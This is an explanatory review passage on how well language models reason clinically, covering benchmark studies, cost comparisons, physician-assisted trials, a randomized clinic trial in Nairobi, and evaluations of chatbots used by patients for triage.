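The test's main weakness is that it rewards agreement with a panel, and the panel can be wrong. If all ten specialists overrate the danger of dental work, an examinee who has read better research loses marks for a correct answer. And if five panelists answer +1 and five answer −1, both answers earn full credit, although a finding cannot make a disease both more and less likely. Panels are also expensive to assemble. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an experiment in which six language models stood in for the experts. That might be good enough for teaching students, but a test of language models needs a human panel.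 For most questions of this kind, nobody has a better answer key. The weakness matters least when a finding is plainly irrelevant, because nearly every panelist will then answer 0.

### Ten models and the red herrings

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues put 750 of these questions to ten language models. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the questions came from ten sets written in several countries, nine of them previously unreleased. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

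The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%.

Surprisingly, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, even though it had doubled the older GPT-4's score on Brodeur and colleagues' management vignettes. The scoring may explain part of the reversal, because a model could gain points on the vignettes by listing many sensible steps, whereas here it had to commit to one number. Training models to reason step by step clearly helped less reliably here than on written diagnosis. But PcMed Project goes too far in suggesting that such training might make models less flexible under uncertainty, since o3 had the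 same kind of training and came first.

The models, especially the reasoning models, chose −2 and +2 too often. On the question about the tooth, a model that answered +2 would lose half the credit despite moving in the right direction. Some of the shortfall may reflect how the models used the scale, and changing every ±2 to ±1 might raise their scores without improving their clinical reasoning. But the size of the shift also matters in practice, because a doctor who becomes nearly certain too early stops looking for other explanations.

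The models' other error was more basic. According to ICT&health's *Study* (2025), they struggled with red herrings, irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians ignore, and tried to explain why they mattered. If the feverish woman's record said that she broke her wrist at nine, nearly every doctor would answer 0. A model might argue that old fractures can harbor infection, which is true of a few patients but no reason to suspect it in her. Exam questions may encourage this habit, because their writers seldom include details that have no purpose.

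*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 61 models on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks that includes the public part of McCoy's questions. Newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the leaders. But the ranking averages performance across many different tasks, so a high rank is not evidence that a model has learned to ignore red herrings.

### Real emergency records

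*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, including McCoy and Rodman, 2025) gives better evidence on newer models. Its questions come from the records of emergency patients at a large academic hospital. For each of 194 cases, an emergency physician listed three to five possible diagnoses and divided the record into steps, each adding new information such as a laboratory result or a scan. At each step, the model rated how the new information changed the chance of a diagnosis, on the same scale from −2 to +2, and then ranked all the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

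The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so their ratings are a loose standard. Mehandru and colleagues therefore used a measure of agreement that penalizes near misses lightly and reversals of direction heavily, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Agreement on each change | Agreement on the final ranking | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
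| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.61 | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.68 | 0.63 | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.65 | 0.57 | 64.2% |

Models released almost a year apart have nearly the same results in the first column, but the second column suggests they have not reached the limit set by the physicians' own disagreement. The two physicians' final rankings correlated with each other at 0.77, while the best model's rankings correlated with the physicians' consensus at 0.63. This gap is more convincing because a consensus is normally less erratic than one person's opinion, and so easier to agree with.

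Extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 on either of the researchers' main measures, and it made Claude's rankings over the course of a case significantly worse. It also made Claude revise its estimates much more often, in 737 of 787 ratings compared with 418 without it. We can't say 737 is too many without knowing how often the physicians revised theirs, but treating 94% of facts as significant looks a lot like the problem with red herrings that McCoy describes.

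To find out what the models lacked, Mehandru and colleagues gave them the physicians' written reasons for each rating. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning then picked the right diagnosis in 85.6% of cases, and in 88.1% when it also had the reasons from all earlier steps. The researchers think this points more to a weakness in how models update beliefs than to missing knowledge. But some of the reasons nearly gave the answer away. One reason was that lung clots are not typically associated with a tender abdomen, "making it the least likely diagnosis". The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may have helped partly by directing the model's attention.

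The researchers also gave each model all the evidence at once, and seven of the eight did worse than when they worked through it in steps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot handle evidence in sequence. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better on all these measures.

The benchmark also has models judge how urgent each case is and whether the patient should go home. With the stages of a visit combined, GPT-5.2 was right for 87.4% of the seriously ill patients and 37.0% of the mildly ill ones. The researchers call this pattern overtriage, meaning that the models treated mild cases as more serious than they were.

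### Plans that cost three times as much

Treating mild cases as serious costs money. Dvir Aran of the Technion, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and colleagues estimated how much in an October 2026 *NEJM AI* study. They gave 24 AI systems 200 notes from real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each system to write plans. They then used 2026 Medicare rates to price the tests and referrals in these plans and in the treating physicians' documented plans. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the AI plans averaged $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' $97. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs, and products made for medicine recommended no less care than general chatbots.

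TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that average costs for the 20 general-purpose systems ranged from $209 to $599, so even the cheapest cost more than twice as much as the physicians. The systems' tests cost $176 per visit, compared with $71 for the physicians' tests. The physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and the systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. They mostly added a standard set that included a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks of blood sugar, thyroid function and cholesterol.

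The prompt explains only part of this excess. A model asked to write a care plan tends to write a full one, and the plans became cheaper when the researchers told the systems to watch costs. But they stayed more expensive than the physicians' plans even when the systems were told to be extremely unwilling to spend money.

Some of the extra testing may be reasonable caution. The physician had seen the patient, and might have skipped the blood tests because the person looked well and could come back on Friday. A system that has only the note is more uncertain, so tests are more useful to it. The researchers compare the plans to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Models don't face lawsuits, but they could have learned the habit from doctors' writing or from rubrics that rarely penalize needless tests.

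The standard set of tests is harder to justify, because one fixed set is unlikely to change the care of patients with very different complaints. It can also do harm by producing false alarms, each of which can lead to more tests. Laboratories usually define the normal range so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A comprehensive metabolic panel measures 14 things, so if they varied independently, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The true share is lower because the measurements are correlated.

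The habit can be changed. Microsoft's MAI-DxO cut testing costs by making its underlying model justify each test, and training may also work. *MedAction* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter open model trained on multi-turn diagnosis solved 70% of 100 hard cases at an average cost of about $1,011, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved 62% at $1,162. The untrained version of the open model cost less, $841, but solved only 46%, so training made the model spend more where it helped. *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) describes another recent study, in which language models usually declined to order low-value tests. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could reject a needless scan when someone asks about it and still add routine blood work to an open-ended plan.

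The physicians' plans are not a perfect standard either. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes, so the cost ratio of 3.2 should not be read as an estimate of waste. The most likely explanation is a habit of thoroughness, which instructions weaken, combined with difficulty concluding that nothing more needs to be done. McCoy's models had similar difficulty with the answer 0.

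### Choices that divide specialists

At the St. Gallen conferences, cancer specialists vote on how to treat early breast cancer when trials have not settled the question. Researchers have asked language models the same questions and counted how often the models agreed with most of the panel. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, the models agreed with the panel's first choice 54% to 64% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 49.2%, on cancers that grow in response to hormones. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* reports 60% to 64% agreement for DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o, and concludes that this is far from what clinical use requires.

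That conclusion may be too harsh. If the panel split 55 to 45 on a question, nearly half its members would also disagree with its first choice. A fairer comparison would measure how often a single panelist agrees with the rest. The first study instead counted a model as agreeing if the panel's choice was among its top two, which raised agreement to between 77% and 89%. But with three options, a random pair would include the panel's choice two-thirds of the time.

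Counting votes also ignores the reasons, which is where critical reasoning would show. Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026), in *Intelligence without intuition*, asked five Austrian physiotherapists to rate the reasons that three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, gave on five published cases of low back pain. Therapists often disagree about the cause and treatment of this condition. The five raters were all lecturers with more than five years of clinical experience. One patient had a cancer pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which is an emergency, while others had long-standing pain made worse by fear of movement. For each case, the model chose tests, then gave a working diagnosis, and then proposed treatment.

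The median ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10 on every measure, which correspond to "competent" or "proficient" on the scale, and the three models did not differ significantly. The written comments were much less favorable. Raters praised the models' structure but called the reasoning checklist-like, and said the models committed too early to one explanation and gave too much weight to single tests. The models also drew up plans for patients without asking what the patients wanted. The raters thought the models' thinking differed most from their own in intuition, meaning the gut feeling an experienced therapist uses to decide what to check first and when to change course.

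Agreement between raters was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, the study's main measure. Knauer and colleagues attribute this to differences in physiotherapists' training and practice. Another likely cause is that the answers were about equally good, which leaves raters little to agree on and pushes this kind of statistic towards zero. Either way, the ratings don't reliably distinguish better answers from worse ones.

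The comments about intuition and empathy should be read with similar caution. The raters knew they were reading a machine's answers, and no physiotherapist wrote answers for comparison. The models were prompted to summarize their reasoning step by step, which almost guarantees answers that read like checklists, and there was no patient to reassure or question. If intuition means quickly recognizing a familiar pattern, GPT-5 did something similar when it guessed diagnoses from 40 words. The more specific complaint, that the models stuck to their first idea and treated minor findings as decisive, is more convincing because McCoy's team found the same fault with a different method.

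### When the answer depends on the patient

Specialists sometimes disagree because the evidence is limited, but even with perfect evidence, the right choice could differ between two patients with the same disease. Suppose the feverish woman has an infected valve, and her doctors know exactly what would happen to 100 patients like her under each treatment. The figures are invented.

| One year later | Operation | Antibiotics alone |
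|---|---|---|
| Living independently | 55 | 60 |
| Alive but needing daily care | 25 | 5 |
| Dead | 20 | 35 |

More patients survive with the operation, 80 compared with 65. But suppose we value a year of independent life at 1, death at 0, and a year of needing daily care at some number in between that the woman chooses. The operation is then better only if her number is above 0.25. If she would find dependence almost as bad as death, she should refuse the operation, and more data about valves would not change that.

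The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used this kind of case in *Computer knows best?* (2019) to criticize IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. Ranking treatments by survival puts living longer ahead of a patient's other goals, and the doctor and patient may not notice. McDougall feared a return to the days when doctors decided for their patients, with the computer now in the doctor's place. She proposed "value-flexible" software that would ask about a patient's goals and rank the options accordingly, and she thought it could help patients take part in decisions more than they do now.

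In a reply that year, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argued that McDougall had confused advice with decisions, since Watson could recommend an operation but the woman and her doctor would still choose. He also thought that she had failed to distinguish machine learning from AI in general, and had overlooked how machine learning might make treatment more personal. McDougall answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks. Di Nucci is right that a ranking is not a decision, but it affects which options a busy doctor mentions, so a hidden value can influence the outcome even when the patient has the last word. Personal data wouldn't solve this either, because a model could learn that women of her age usually choose the operation, and she might still be the exception.

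Language models have weakened the practical side of McDougall's objection, since a doctor can tell one in plain words that the patient dreads a nursing home and ask for a new plan. The new plan may not be good, though, and the physiotherapists' complaint about plans made without the patient suggests that models may not ask about a patient's wishes unprompted. Researchers could test how well a model uses those wishes by giving it the same case several times with different stated wishes. The recommendation should change when, and only when, the wishes bear on the choice. Some of these cases could be scored without a specialist panel, because recommending surgery to a patient who has clearly refused it is wrong whatever the specialists think of surgery.

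### What a creative inference would be

People who doubt that machines can reason like clinicians often mention creativity. In medicine, an inference might reasonably count as creative if the usual associations would not have produced it and it helps the patient. Philosophers use the term "abduction" for inferring a hypothesis that would explain puzzling facts, and some abductions take more imagination than others.

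The scurvy case in Microsoft's study is a modest example. Bleeding gums are a textbook sign of scurvy, but few doctors today expect to see the disease. MAI-DxO connected the patient's gums, surgery and diet using links already in the medical literature, so it combined known facts in an unusual way. Doctors do this too, and most of the diagnoses they admire as brilliant are probably made this way.

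More unusually, the neonatal nurses learned to spot infections from signs that were in no textbook, which required watching many babies closely and remembering what happened to them. A language model that reads only records could make such a discovery only if the staff had written down the relevant signs before anyone knew they mattered.

Treatment also leaves room for creativity. Suppose the feverish woman needs six weeks of intravenous antibiotics but looks after a disabled husband two hours from the hospital. Her doctor might choose a once-daily drug and arrange for a visiting nurse to give it. Whether this plan counts as creative depends partly on who is judging, since a specialist might consider it routine and a new doctor might find it ingenious.

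None of the common tests measures any of this well. Tests that score the final diagnosis give the same credit whether a model reached it through imagination or remembered the case, and every published case has a diagnosis that some doctor has already made. Rubrics omit good ideas that their writers did not have. The script concordance test is stricter, because an answer that no panelist chose earns zero even if it is right. A model could therefore score badly on it either because its judgment was poor or because it saw something that the panel missed.

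A better test would start with undiagnosed patients. Doctors and models would each propose explanations, and a third group would remove any that the treating team had already considered and check the rest without knowing who proposed them. The researchers would count how many of the remaining explanations proved right. They would also count the wrong ones and the tests used to check them, because a doctor or model that suggested 40 unlikely diseases for every patient would sometimes be right.

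## Do the results carry over to clinics and patients?

A model's answer helps a patient only if somebody gives the model the right facts, reads the answer, believes it when it is right and acts on it. Most experiments skip these steps, including the one in which o1 read emergency patients' records. Whether the user is a doctor or a patient also matters a great deal.

### Doctors using GPT-4 on written cases

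In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on vignettes with either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the whole write-up.

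The median scores, which Brodeur and colleagues later compared with o1-preview's, were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the physicians' scores, even though the model did much better alone than they did.

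The same group then tested management reasoning in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). In the study, 92 physicians worked through five vignettes that revealed the patient's story in stages, the same ones on which o1-preview later scored 86%. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

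Part of the gain came from longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced it to 3.7 points. The rubric also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, although a separate review rated similar shares of answers as potentially causing severe harm (7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without). Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Oddly, GPT-4 helped the physicians with management, where it was only slightly ahead of them, but barely helped with diagnosis, where it was far ahead. This may be because doctors can add a good suggestion to a management plan without giving anything up, but must abandon a diagnosis they have settled on to accept another.

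### Why a doctor with a model can do worse than the model alone

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients separately. The figures are invented.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 65 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

The doctor alone is right 70 times and the model 90 times. If she sees the model's answer before deciding and always accepts it, she scores 90. If she keeps her own answer in four out of five disagreements, whoever is right, she scores 74: the 65 cases both got right, 5 of the 25 only the model got right, and 4 of the 5 only she got right. To beat the model, she has to overrule it selectively. Even if she keeps her own answer in all five cases where only she is right, she must still accept the model's answer in more than 20 of the 25 cases where only it is right.

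Doctors find it hard to overrule a model only when it is wrong, because its wrong answers are often as well written as its right ones, as the clear explanations that accompanied GPT-4o-mini's mistakes suggest. They will therefore reject many good suggestions if they distrust the model and accept the bad ones too if they trust it.

A doctor may also get a worse answer from the model than the researchers did. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds and entered the full case each time. The physicians had no such preparation, and only 8 of the 50 used the chatbot at least once a week. Goh and colleagues suggest training clinicians to write better prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software.

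How a model presents its advice matters too. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Both gains could easily be due to chance, although physicians who received advice did better overall than those who received none.

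The gap in the diagnosis trial may partly reflect documentation, because the vignettes award points for it. A physician who used GPT-4 only to check a hunch would have gained few points, even if the check was useful.

### The average gain across studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians to estimate how much language models improve diagnosis. The gain was 0.20 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Their updated analysis of 42 studies published up to June 2026 found a gain of 0.22, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

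An effect of 0.22 means that the average doctor with a model would outscore about 59% of doctors without one, where 50% would mean no benefit. Goh and colleagues expected scores in their diagnosis trial to have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so an effect of this size would add three or four points. The gain is small but very unlikely to be zero.

The pooled figure is weak evidence about current models because it averages old and new ones. The gain also varied a great deal by specialty and model, and most of the studies took place in simulated settings. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which tested a newer model, found a much larger gain. In that study, 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and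 from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

Some of that rise may come from seeing each case twice, since no group did the second round without the model. A suggestion should also help most with rare diseases, because the doctor may never have thought of the right answer, and recognizing it is easier than recalling it.

### A trial in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no doctor to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial in these clinics.

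The tool, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic record. As the officer typed, the model read the notes without being asked and showed a green signal if it found no problems, yellow for a minor problem, or red for a critical one, with advice to read. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice. Model use cost about four cents per consultation.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri had to record the heart rate before the model could use it, but the model then suggested what to examine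 next.

Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomized the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer who used the tool with one patient could not easily forget its advice when treating the next. Of the officers, 52 worked with the tool and 51 without it. Patients did not know which group they were in. Research assistants phoned them on days 3 and 14.

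The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited.

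The raw and adjusted figures show opposite effects, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officer does, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is based on fewer than 200 failures. Michigan Public's "23% decrease in treatment failures" describes the adjusted odds. Readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that fewer patients in the AI group had failures.

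The notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and was more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had the tool. In an earlier OpenAI and Penda Health study of nearly 40,000 visits, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex.

However, the tool may have improved the notes more than the treatment, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record and it was designed to spot gaps there. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or treated high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the model cost to run.

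The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4%. This resembles the doctor who rejects too many of the model's correct answers, although an officer who saw the patient in person may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes.

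The trial was too small to settle the main question. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a pop-up message. Detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda's existing system of audits and feedback may also have left less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic.

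### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients may also not know which facts matter. Suppose the feverish woman consults a chatbot from home. She might leave out her artificial valve and get sensible advice about flu. Or she might mention the valve, get a list of four possibilities that includes an infected valve, and pick a strained back. Both would be failures of communication. If she mentioned everything and the chatbot told her to see her doctor next week, the failure would be in its reasoning.

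In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues partly separated these failures. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used their usual methods, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

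The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for any relevant condition that a model had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participants who named one in their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
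| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Performance dropped at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

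The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups chose the right response to the symptoms about 43% of the time.

Some of the failures came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. They were much better at naming a disease than at judging how urgent it was.

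Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. This is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark in which a model supplies the patient's answers, including SDBench.

The participants were acting from a script and were not ill, so they may have tried less hard or known less about the symptoms than real patients would. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

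### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

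In vignettes with one clear answer, the chatbot gave emergencies too low a priority in 33 of 64 responses (52%), and it told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. The messages contained the necessary facts, so poor communication by the patient cannot explain the errors.

The 52% comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma case, the chatbot described the carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

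Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. Sokol and colleagues described the same difficulty using two patients whose measurements are the same at noon. The chatbot was also easier to sway in borderline cases. When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, its answer changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Its crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and less reliably when patients had described a method.

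Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned whether the test was fair. The test required a single-letter answer, banned clarifying questions and told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. They gave the 60 original vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the format of the questions and answers.

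| Question | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Priority too low, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The share of emergencies given too low a priority varied threefold with the answer format. It was higher with free text, the opposite of what one would expect if the forced letter had been the problem. The scoring explains this, because every free-text answer that counted as too low told the patient to be seen the same day, and the graders classed that as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if another sign appeared, as a doctor on the telephone might.

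In the paper's own smaller test, the answer format changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice on one asthma case. The model never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it was safe. All the errors the six models made with the original wording also concerned the asthma patient, so this kind of case seems hard for models in general.

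Newer chatbots still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a priority in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. By contrast, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that a product made for clinicians tended towards caution.

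A patient can't easily tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots stated high confidence in about 96% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they gave an emergency too low a priority. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Models that interview patients

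Real patients seldom volunteer everything that matters, so doctors ask questions. Google built AMIE, a conversational system, to do the same. Its early tests used actors trained to play patients, and the management trial cites the results, among others, as evidence that language models can take a history better than physicians.

AMIE is also the Gemini model that Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried on 100 clinic patients. It listed the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but with so few patients, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. In Bean's study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a system designed to ask questions loses less information than one that relies on the user to volunteer it. AMIE's patients also knew their own symptoms, while Bean's participants had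 to remember someone else's.

A list that contains the right disease does not help a patient who cannot pick it out, and this was the second place where Bean's participants went wrong. AMIE's patients went on to see a doctor, so that study does not show what they would have done with the list on their own. It was a feasibility study, meant to test whether the system could work in a clinic at all, and 100 patients are far too few to show whether anyone recovered sooner.

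Randomized trials of chatbots that talk to patients have begun to appear. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, one of a chatbot meant to ease the move from primary care to a specialist and one of a primary care chatbot that its community helped design. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, who worked on both GPT-4 trials, told Michigan Public that the biggest benefit may be quicker and more reliable access to care. A chatbot that is only moderately good at interviewing patients might be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise see nobody, and comparisons with doctors do not measure that benefit.

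Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is more cautious. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses Bean's study and the ChatGPT Health test. In it, he writes that the real test for patient-facing tools is how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians are still ahead.

### What clinicians ask

Clinicians are already using AI before trials have finished. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026. Together, the clinicians in the study sent 270 million queries.

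Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Clinicians therefore use AI most for the part of clinical reasoning with the least evidence, since researchers have tested models far more on diagnosis than on management. Clinicians also often asked about areas outside their own specialty.

But a doctor who asks about treatment may only be looking something up, such as the usual antibiotic for a kidney infection in a patient with weak kidneys. Rodman uses OpenEvidence in a similar way to check drug doses. The researchers used a language model to classify the queries by purpose and topic, which does not show how often doctors handed over the decision. OpenEvidence also attracts people who want answers with references, so the mix of questions may differ on general chatbots.

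For now, these clinicians seem to use the tool only after the patient has been examined and someone has worked out what to ask. The doctor who types a question about the feverish woman has already found out about her valve and decided that it matters. Much of the open-ended reasoning is done by then. Anupam Jena, one of the study's leaders, said there is still little information on how this use affects patients.

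### Outcome evidence for narrow tools and language models

Evidence on patient outcomes is stronger for the best narrow tools than for language models, but weaker than the tools' accuracy scores suggest. The Swedish breast-screening trial had about ten times as many participants as the Penda trial, and it counted cancers that appeared between screenings, a fairly direct measure of patient benefit, though less direct than deaths. The retinal trial and the sepsis validations measured accuracy, which is even less direct evidence that patients do better.

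The two kinds of trial also had different aims. The Swedish researchers wanted to know whether radiologists could safely do less reading, so they only had to rule out a meaningful loss. Agweyu and colleagues added a tool to ordinary consultations and hoped to reduce failures, so they had to show an improvement. The Penda tool would have met the Swedish margin, which allowed up to 20% more bad outcomes, because the upper end of its interval was 8% higher odds. But Agweyu and colleagues had not set such a margin beforehand, and they caution that the trial gives little information about rare harms. The tool did not save the officers time, as consultations lasted about 11 minutes with or without it.

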